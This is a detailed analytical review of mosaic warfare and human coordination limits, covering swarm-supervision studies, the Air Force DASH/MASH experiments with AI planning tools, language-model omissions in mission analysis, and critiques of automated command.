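*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) found that a mosaic force can exploit this kind of asymmetry, but that the advantage shrinks as forces grow. That makes sense, since a side with twenty ships can also divide its strength finely. RAND's *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020) similarly reports that, with one type of resource, splitting forces generally helps most when resources are scarce and the enemy's forces are concentrated.

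Grana and colleagues found an exception. The mosaic side keeps its advantage at any size when units have several capabilities whose effects vary by battlefield. But this variety also makes the number of possible plans grow quickly, so a large mosaic force may keep its advantage in the same conditions that make it hardest to coordinate.

A Blotto player needs no time or staff to choose a distribution, whether there are 28 options or 28 million. The RAND results are decent evidence that smaller units can make a force harder to counter, but they don't show whether commanders could cope with those units. The models are also fairly simple. Grana and colleagues call for more realistic games that include kill chains and limited stocks of missiles. According to *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (2025), few studies have explicitly considered several types of resource.

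A separate RAND study, *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces*, looked more directly at coordination. It used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual units follow their own rules. The researchers varied how finely they split capabilities among platforms, how they mixed them across the battlefield and how quickly units could combine for a mission. They found that independent platforms need effective orchestration to deal with more complex targets, and called orchestration a critical need for future investment. DARPA, a backer of the concept, sponsored the study.

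### The Norwegian critique

Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022), of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), assessed mosaic warfare for Norway's Defence Commission in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring*. He points out that DARPA funded the main reports on the concept and says readers should take this into account. He was not surprised that the mosaic team did well in the wargames, because China and Russia could not change their way of fighting in response. That claim is slightly too strong, since the referees could adjust the script, but their adjustments are a poor substitute for an opponent who wants to win.

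He also doubts that people would really keep both command and control if war moved faster than they could follow. He thinks the supposed need for speed leads militaries to adopt more autonomy, which makes war faster and creates a need for still more autonomy. If he is right, militaries partly cause each other's coordination overload. A staff that has an hour to plan today might have ten minutes once both sides have automated, even if neither adds any platforms.

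Reichborn-Kjennerud's other main worry is escalation. An enemy that cannot tell what a force is about to do may decide to strike first. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that an adversary might see a complex, uncertain deployment as preparation for an attack, or as a sign of weakness, and they recommend keeping some traditional units in place because those units are more predictable.

He still thinks Norway could learn from the concept's idea of spreading functions across smaller groups, and he cautiously suggests that this helped Ukraine against Russia. But he offers no data on commanders' workload, so his doubts about human control are no better tested than the advocates' hopes.

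### Has anyone measured the burden?

The wargames included two of the four combinations of force and planning method needed to separate the effects of the platforms from those of the software.

| Force | People plan by hand | Software proposes plans |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Traditional team | Not tried |
| Mosaic | Not tried | Mosaic team |

The missing combination in the bottom row matters more for coordination overload. If a human staff had struggled to manage the mosaic force alone but managed it well with the software, that would have been strong evidence for the advocates' argument. The missing combination in the top row would have shown how much the software helps when there are fewer platforms to coordinate.

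The researchers mostly left the burden of coordination out of the games by assuming that a working controller would handle it. They then observed how quickly people could choose among the controller's plans. Their published results cover planning times, actions and losses, but not how hard the players were working or how well they understood the plans they approved. The turns represented hours of fighting, so we can learn little from the games about decisions that a crew must make in seconds.

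A better test would give the same officers the same mosaic force with and without the software, keep the staff the same size, and have a live team play the enemy. The human planners should be free to divide the force into cells or delegate, as a real staff would. Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, urged the Pentagon to define a measure of merit for mosaic warfare, which could sensibly include the load on friendly commanders.

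The clearest sign of overload in the wargames was the traditional team's very slow fifth turn. That team had fewer, larger units than the mosaic team, and Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to heavier fighting and mounting losses, not to the number of platforms.

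## How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have been trying for more than twenty years to measure the kind of workload that players faced in the mosaic wargames but that the games did not measure. Their usual measure is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without losing performance.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to instruct it or sort out its problem. Together they give a simple formula:

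$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a drone works alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works, the operator has time to help nine others like it, so one person can supervise at most ten drones. This limit is called the fan-out. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that designers can raise it by building robots that can work alone for longer or by making each interaction shorter.

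The formula describes an unusually orderly day. According to Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, it assumes that the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence, with no false alarms. In practice two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones by one person, therefore added waiting time:

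$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each drone waits 30 seconds for attention, the fan-out in the example drops from 10 to 5.5.

Waiting time also depends on the size of the fleet. In a standard queueing model, where drones need help at random times but the averages are still 270 and 30 seconds, a drone waits about 16 seconds for its turn in a fleet of five and about a minute in a fleet of ten. An engineer who puts waiting times measured with five drones into the formula will therefore be too optimistic about a fleet of ten.

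### Why the formula fails for swarms

The fan-out formula treats each machine as a separate job. In a swarm, the operator usually chooses a behaviour, sometimes called a "play", for a whole group, and software works out which machine does what. If the operator orders the swarm to watch a building, the software might send the six nearest drones with suitable cameras.

If one 30-second order covers 20 drones, each drone takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the original formula gives a fan-out of 181. That figure means very little, because the drones are no longer independent. They get in each other's way at take-off and share a radio network, so one fault can cause problems for all 20 at once.

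The number of robots may hardly matter if the controls are simple enough. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports an online study in which people without special training controlled large numbers of simple simulated robots. Every robot received the same command, so a bigger swarm did not need more commands. Participants performed better with a very simple display of the swarm. Such a display helps with pushing an object across a screen, but an operator who sees only the outline of a swarm cannot tell that one drone has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

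### The OFFSET field trials

DARPA tested larger swarms outdoors in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

The "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the vehicles in it. The vehicles were small commercial drones and ground robots costing about $750 to $3,900 each. At the start of a shift, the commander loaded a plan the team had written beforehand and triggered its phases. The vehicles searched buildings for clues to the location of an important target, then tried to secure it. The commander could add orders along the way, either choosing particular vehicles or letting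 software choose them.

On most of the main days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones that the commander controlled in the same way. The headline figure of 100 therefore does not show that one person supervised 100 real vehicles at once. On 16 November a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but the team had only 91 real ones, so at least 12 were simulated. The 103 also counts every vehicle used after the team added the simulated ones, and these were not necessarily all active at the same time.

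#### How the researchers estimated workload

The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table measured noise. Software turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

The scores are rough, partly because the researchers had trained the software on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so they used an average value for visual workload, even though they expected vision to be one of the main demands. The noise meter failed for much of the exercise. Stress also raises heart rate, which probably inflated some scores. The method is better at showing when the commander's workload rose than how close the commander was to making mistakes.

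#### How often the commanders were overloaded

The workload score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours of recordings. Most of the peaks were short. The paper's abstract describes workload as crossing the threshold "frequently", which is also fair, since it did so in eight of the twelve recorded shifts.

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to how much overload occurred:

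| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---:|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4.30 p.m. | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 1.30 p.m. | 140 real and 50 simulated, with two commanders | 0% |

These shifts were not a controlled comparison. Different people commanded the two shifts with 26 vehicles. On the 18th the researchers measured only one of the two commanders, and network faults kept many vehicles idle.

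The shift on the 17th offers a better comparison, because the same person commanded throughout. The exercise's longest spell of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came when the team had loaded only 30 simulated vehicles and was struggling with a faulty network. The commander was writing orders by hand, and the system kept failing when he or she tried to issue them. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the score stayed mostly in the normal range. The comparison still makes large swarms look slightly easier to command than they are, because the simulated vehicles could not block each other as real ones did.

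#### What set off the peaks

Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift on the 16th, and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Vehicles blocked each other near the launch area. Normally the commander would have let them resolve this on their own, but because the visitors were waiting, the commander issued new orders. More than half of that day's overload estimates came from this period. The highest score came when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out.

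The commanders' accounts fit this pattern. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It would assign real and simulated drones to the same order, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another point, the commander was giving orders while position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described to the researchers as "flying blind."

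On the 18th the two commanders shared the work by dividing their part of the town between them. One said this lowered the workload, but the other said it raised it, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary.

#### What the missions left out

In the exercise, printed tags that a camera can read much like a barcode stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. When a vehicle read a tag, the software looked up what it meant, and vehicles "neutralised" hostile tags over Bluetooth. The commander never had to judge whether a blurred figure was armed, and nobody had to decide whether to kill anyone.

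Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase workload. They also considered live video, which a commander would probably want before approving an attack. The team had found video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the images were poor and the connection was weak. They expect even a few video feeds to add to the workload.

The commanders also had advantages that a junior officer in combat would lack. Both had helped develop the system and been on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and relayed messages. The exercise is good evidence that a well-supported expert can direct a large swarm on a search mission, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks that person could judge properly.

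### What happens to awareness as the fleet grows

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined what operators know about the machines they supervise. Six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset, which places a three-dimensional model in the user's real surroundings. Each pilot worked with 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session to ask questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

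| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots kept a fair understanding of the mission but lost track of individual drones. Some pilots actively improved the routes when they had five drones, but pilots with fifteen mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded.

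The total number of points inspected still rose with each increase in the number of drones, from 198 to 382 and then about 480. Someone who cares only about coverage would therefore choose fifteen drones, but someone who has to know what each drone is doing would be uneasy with ten. Points per drone may have declined at fifteen simply because the mission had only 532 points and the drones were running out of places to inspect.

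Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 but called it an upper bound, because delays and faults in real flights would take up more of the pilot's time. They consider 5 to 10 drones a more practical range. Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and the missions did not include military tasks. The researchers also made GPS faults more common in larger fleets, which is realistic, but the experiment therefore can't separate the strain of supervising more drones from the strain of handling more faults.

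### When the size of the swarm changes

In combat, the number of machines a person controls will change as some are lost and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload in an online study of 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

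After a small reduction in the number of drones, participants tended to rate their workload as high as, or higher than, when they had watched the same smaller number twice in a row. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same as, or lower than, when they had watched the larger number twice in a row. When the number changed by eight or more, these effects disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions. Hunt and colleagues present most of these results as graphs, without numerical effect sizes or significance tests, so it is hard to say how much the differences matter.

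If the finding holds in combat, a commander who loses two boats from a group of twelve may not feel any less busy. But that is far from certain, because spotting a missing colour is a test of attention, and the researchers say software could do most such monitoring. An operator would then spend most of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### How much a language model helps

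*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives operators more help with those tasks. Formal rules set the order of the robots' tasks, a language model proposes the steps for each task, and other software assigns the steps to robots. The operator checks the proposals and can change them. The operator's role is closer to directing robots at the scene of an emergency than to drafting a battle plan for a staff.

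The researchers tested the system with 18 volunteers, of whom 3 had relevant professional expertise, in simulated rescue missions at a chemical plant. Compared with manual planning, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, or 77%. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell by 49%, and non-experts needed 48 seconds to plan instead of 101. Measured stress fell by only 11.2%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 49% figure to physiological stress, but the results section gives it for the questionnaire.)

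These are large gains over planning everything by hand, but that is a fairly weak baseline. The operator also still had plenty to do. In one 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds. The researchers used three operators when they tested the system on eight real robots.

The human checks also improved the results. Without them, the system's score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The software removed a lot of routine work, but the mission still depended on a person catching wrong proposals.

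### Counting judgements instead of machines

The limits in these studies differ widely. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that performance can suffer once a person supervises more than about three robots, while the OFFSET researchers claim success with 100. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because the number depends so much on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

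Much of this gap makes sense if the main limit is the number of decisions that need human judgement. Sixty craft patrolling open water might each find one doubtful contact per hour. If an operator needs 45 seconds to judge each contact, the work takes 45 minutes of every hour. Six drones over a crowded port might each find a doubtful contact every two minutes. That makes three contacts and 135 seconds of work every minute, so the smaller fleet needs three operators, compared with one for the larger fleet.

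The OFFSET trials support this explanation. Workload rose when commanders had to interpret a confusing situation or choose vehicles by hand, and one commander comfortably managed more than 100 simulated vehicles. But none of these experiments tested the explanation directly. To do that, researchers would have to keep the number of machines fixed while changing the number of doubtful contacts, and then do the reverse.

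One person may be able to direct a very large group of platforms if software can reliably handle the routine assignments, so adding platforms does not automatically make human supervision impossible. However, more sensors usually find more contacts, and each possible attack may need its own judgement. A commander could therefore direct the swarm easily and still have too little time to consider each attack.

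We know least about how people would cope in combat. None of the participants had to approve a real killing or work under fire for days with little sleep. A capable enemy would also try to make the difficult decisions arrive together, for example by jamming the network just as dozens of decoys appear. An accidental network fault caused the longest overload at Fort Campbell, and these studies did not test the effect of an opponent causing one deliberately.

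## What changes when software drafts the battle plans?

The mosaic wargames assumed a working machine controller. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing real software for parts of that job. In these tests the software drafted options in seconds, while people took 15 minutes or more. The gain looks much smaller, though still large, when the timing includes how long people take to choose among the options.

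### The first two DASH experiments

In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, or Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, developers from several companies and an Air Force unit wrote tools for one kind of decision. The service then compared the results with those that air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, achieved without the tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the aim as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that gives orders to kill.

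In the first experiment, in April, US and Canadian battle managers worked out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield. They ran one combat scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. Henley (2025), who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the human-machine teams decided seven times as fast on average. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. But the teams used the software second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

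The task in DASH 2, held in July, was to choose weapons for a target. An attack may also need a surveillance aircraft and a data link. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, battle managers tried the tools in 45-minute simulations and got ranked lists of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that AI produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

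### Fast plans that would not work

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs DASH, gave reporters a more cautious account of the second experiment. He said the software produced 10 plans in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). However, some of the software's plans would not have worked. His example was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*), a mistake that is easy to miss without checking the forecast.

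Claude told The War Zone that this was partly because the developers had only two weeks, which was too little time to build in checks (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

His account is compatible with the official claim that the software was as accurate as people. Suppose 30% of options fail in both cases. A staff that drafts 200 options produces 60 bad ones, while software that drafts 6,000 produces 1,800, so someone has 30 times as many errors to catch.

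The published speeds are harder to reconcile. Claude's times imply the software was 120 times as fast, while Breaking Defense arrived at 400 times by counting plans per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times as fast. They may have timed different parts of the experiment, but the published accounts don't explain the differences.

### What lies behind the 97% figure

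In DASH 3, held in September 2025, software tools drafted whole courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. The Air Force graded the results, but Henley doesn't give the grading method, the number of plans or the tools' average score.

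Ohlund acknowledged the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that their software could use it. The times of 19 minutes and one minute don't include this human work.

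The 97% also does not show that developers had solved the problem Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

Still, more than half of the human plans failed, which gives some support to the claim that people cannot work through the combinations in time. But planners might fail as often with only a few platforms if the problems were unfamiliar. To test whether the number of combinations or the unfamiliarity caused the failures, the Air Force could give experienced planners familiar problems and gradually add platforms.

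Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If all 13 took equal time, doing this one instantly would save less than 8% of the total.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH, short for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, Space Force personnel joined the battle managers, and four allied countries observed. The process, as Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, describes it, had three stages:

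1. One tool recommended actions that could be taken against a target.
2. Another ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action.
3. A third added the support that each option would need, and so turned it into a course of action.

Mistakes can accumulate along a chain of three tools. If each tool's first choice is sound 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three choices are sound only 73% of the time. An action that the first tool leaves out never reaches the others.

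The operators judged the software's logic and reported faults to developers sitting directly behind them. This helps improve a tool but is a weak independent test, because the operators were helping to build the software they judged. One operator, Captain Adam Sochia, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed a significant gain in speed.

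Another DASH followed in July 2026. A photo caption in Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes tools for recommending actions against targets and drafting courses of action. A Space Force member led the crew, which worked with and without the companies' tools while the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who led the Air Force laboratory's part, says in the article that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Henley gives no figures for speed, quality or workload.

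Participants seem to like the tools. In the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost said the 2025 versions were "not perfect" but that operators would love to have them tomorrow.

### Reviewing 6,000 options

Reading the 6,000 options from DASH 2 at one minute each would take 100 hours. A headquarters would need 100 reviewers to finish within the hour the software took to produce them, or one reviewer who spent 0.6 seconds on each option.

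A commander doesn't have to read all 6,000 options, because there are 300 for each of the 20 problems and each problem needs only one that works. If 70% of the options are valid and the reviewer always recognises a valid one, the reviewer will read an average of 1.4 options per problem. At about a minute per option, all 20 problems take about 29 minutes.

A reviewer who stops at the first workable option reads about 29 of the 6,000 options, or 0.5%. At one minute per option, this takes about 29 minutes, which is manageable if a minute is long enough to notice that an infrared weapon will not work through the cloud. At five minutes per option, it takes almost two and a half hours. Because the reviewer reads so few options and the first workable one may be poor, the order of the list matters a great deal.

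### How a scoring rule chooses the plan

Suppose a commander wants to disable a coastal radar, and the software scores each plan as its percentage chance of success minus some points for each missile used.

| Plan | Chance of success | Missiles used | Score at 1 point per missile | Score at 3 points | Score at 6 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 12 | **78** | 54 | 18 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 76 | **68** | 56 |
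| C | 70% | 2 | 68 | 64 | **58** |

Each plan ranks first under one of the three rules, although the plans themselves don't change. Whoever sets the points per missile is making a command decision about how much risk of failure to accept in order to save missiles.

According to Ohlund, the DASH 2 software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent. But an instruction to conserve missiles does not specify whether a missile is worth one point or six. Somebody has to choose the number, and it may be a programmer who has never met the commander. A commander who sees only the ranked list may not realise that it depends on a number they could change.

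Filtering has a stronger effect than ranking because it removes plans from the list. If the software discards every plan with less than a 75% chance of success, a commander who would accept 70% in order to save ten missiles will not see plan C. The list can also be repetitive, since the ten highest-scoring plans may be the same attack with ten different take-off times, which leaves the commander no real choice of approach.

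Human staffs also filter options, usually without writing down their rules. At DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of using an RC-135 surveillance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A ranked list that includes the satellite gives him a wider choice than habit does. However, a commander can ask a staff officer which ideas he or she rejected, but can check this with software only if the developers keep the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them. A shared scoring rule would also give every headquarters that used it the same preferences, which could make their tactics easier for an enemy to predict.

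In MASH, options were filtered in layers. Ohlund noted that battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so they prepare options for a general who does. He wants the software to help them present a "menu of decisions" to the right commander. The general would then choose from the options that three tools and a battle manager had kept.

### Plans with something missing

An officer can check a false statement in a plan against the source documents. Noticing an omission requires knowing what should be there, which may mean repeating much of the analysis.

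Language models, the technology behind chatbots, seem particularly prone to leaving things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Military planning experts wrote ten to twelve documents for each of ten fictional crises, along with 1,257 requirements for a good brief. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

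On average, the models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They did worst, at 31%, on identifying what information the commander would still need before deciding. About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions, fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements, and the researchers could not classify 28%. The average brief also contained about four of the specific mistakes that the experts had listed in advance.

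Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test human staffs, so their results cannot show that people would do better. Another language model did the grading. The researchers compared its grades with those of four trained planners, who agreed only moderately with one another. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which makes planning software that the US military uses.

Donovan, a program that can draft battle plans, was used in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team that asked it for ideas early in the game. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team worked from it for 30 minutes before realising this. Even then, one player replied, "The machine said it was okay." This is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wilcox and Metcalf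 say the team nearly lost the game because of it.

In another exercise that month, student Army strategists were developing a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion is too strong, since the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and Donovan was running GPT-4o, now an old model. But the 2026 models in MA-Bench also left out a lot, so omissions remain a risk.

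### Less drafting and more checking

The reported gains depend partly on whether the clock stopped when the software produced its options or when people finished the job.

| Experiment | What the figure covers | Times as fast |
|---|---|---:|
| DASH 1 | Decisions by people with software | 7 |
| DASH 2 | Options from software | 16 to 120 |
| DASH 3 | Plans from software | 10 to more than 19 |
| MASH | Taskings completed by people with software | 5 or 6 |

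The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the MASH figure is one captain's estimate, but it is what one would expect if people now account for most of the remaining time. Five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour is 8 to 12 minutes each. Even if each of the three tools took a full minute, at least five minutes per tasking went to something else, such as reading, choosing and correcting.

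Faster drafting substantially reduces the work if the number of plans stays fixed. If checking a plan takes five minutes, the DASH 3 drafting times imply that the total time per plan falls from 24 minutes to 6, while checking grows from about a fifth of the work to five-sixths. The saving shrinks if people have to check a machine's plan more thoroughly than one they wrote themselves. If their own plan needs no separate check, the software saves time only when checking its plan takes less than 18 minutes. The War College team needed 30 minutes to find the flaw in its plan, though that was a much larger kind of plan.

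The relief also disappears if the force uses the extra speed to attempt more. Staff who need 19 minutes per plan can give a commander about three plans an hour, which take 15 minutes to check at five minutes each. Software that delivers a plan every minute creates five hours of checking per hour. The commander is then overloaded again unless someone limits the number of plans or accepts less checking.

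At a conference in September 2025, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, favoured narrow uses of AI where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. People could then check the AI's answers quickly, but this approach would exclude many of the unfamiliar combinations that make mosaic warfare attractive.

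## Why do critics say coordination will not force automated command?

Cropsey prefers narrow uses of AI, and so assumes that a military can choose how much to automate. The overload argument implies that it will have little choice once its forces are large and varied enough. Some critics of that argument think officers can keep dividing the work among themselves. Others argue that software cannot do the part of command that matters, that faster decisions bring little advantage, or that militaries automate for reasons that have little to do with coordination.

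### Armies already divide the work

Officers have long delegated through mission command to direct more soldiers than they could follow themselves. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that mission command remains critical in fast and crowded fighting, even for routine tasks. Units that trust each other and share an outlook need less direction from senior commanders, so they may move faster through the OODA loop, John Boyd's decision cycle.

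*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* links the origins of mission command partly to inventions that let armies act faster than their leaders could direct them. If that is right, armies have faced a version of coordination overload before and responded by delegating to people. The article also cites a 1990s prediction that mission command would die "with the last non-digital company command".

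Delegation reduces the amount of coordination needed. If any two of sixty craft might have to coordinate with each other, there are 1,770 possible pairs. Splitting the craft into six groups of ten, each under its own officer, leaves 270 pairs within the groups and 15 among the officers, about one-sixth of the original number. The commander then has to set only six goals. The traditional team in the third mosaic wargame recovered some of its speed this way when its players began trusting subordinate units with tactics.

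But some tasks are hard to divide. Suppose a raid needs a decoy, a jammer, a sensor and two launchers, each from a different group, to act within the same ten seconds. If each has a 90% chance of being on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is only 59%. An officer who sees only one group cannot correct this, though a timetable agreed beforehand can, until the enemy does something it did not allow for.

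According to Johnson's summary of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, complex systems usually need decentralised control, while tightly coupled systems need central control because a failure in one part spreads quickly to others and somebody must respond in time. Neither arrangement fully suits a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow doubted that delegation would solve this problem, because nobody can foresee how such a system's failures will combine.

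A mosaic force would have both properties if its units constantly borrowed sensors and launchers from one another. Its designers could loosen the coupling by keeping each launcher with its own sensor and decoy, but then they would lose many of the combinations they wanted.

Delegation also moves work to the people with the smallest staffs. Johnson expects that junior leaders will have to judge whether an AI prediction is reliable, whether acting on it would be ethical, and whether the system needs adjusting. He thinks running the whole cycle alone would probably be too much for them.

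Mission command and automation can work together, however. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) treat it as normal, even useful, that senior and junior officers know different things. They would use AI to condense the reports going up the chain of command and the guidance coming down. Such software would relieve officers of reading and leave them to work out their own tactics.

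### Calculation is not judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI will make people more important in war. They use economic reasoning that they had outlined in a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter to go with it. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more demand for the good data and human judgment that go with it.

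By prediction they mean filling in missing information from the data available, and by judgment they mean deciding what each outcome is worth. In the weapon-target formula, prediction supplies the chance $p_{ij}$ that a shot destroys its target, and judgment supplies the target's value $V_j$. Whether a machine can take over a task depends on both:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
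| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, because other military tasks often involve poor data and hard judgments. A clever enemy will also try to change the problem that the software has learned to solve.

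Sometimes a commander can specify in advance exactly when to take an action. One judgment then covers many cases, and authority tends to move to the top of the organisation. When the details matter too much to specify this in advance, each prediction needs a fresh judgment, and junior people make more of the decisions.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect faster and more precise operations to need more coordination between units. They associate the recent growth in surveillance with larger headquarters and better-educated staff, and expect AI to continue that trend. They give good reasons to think that machines will not replace commanders, but their account also suggests that machines could overload them. For example, if software flags 60 possible targets an hour and each takes two minutes to judge, judging them all will take up two people's full time.

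Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while command needs abduction, which reasons from the facts at hand to the best explanation. For example, an officer who sees enemy ships switch off their radars and turn for home has to decide whether they are short of fuel, setting a trap or obeying a ceasefire. Hunter and Bowen argue that more data and computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

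The distinction is useful, but "never" is too strong. In the mission-analysis tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, language models met 33% of the requirements they had to infer, which is poor but well above zero. Hunter and Bowen also treat undecidability as a major hurdle, meaning that for some problems no procedure can give the right answer in every case. But people have no such procedure either, and a commander needs only a good enough answer to the case at hand.

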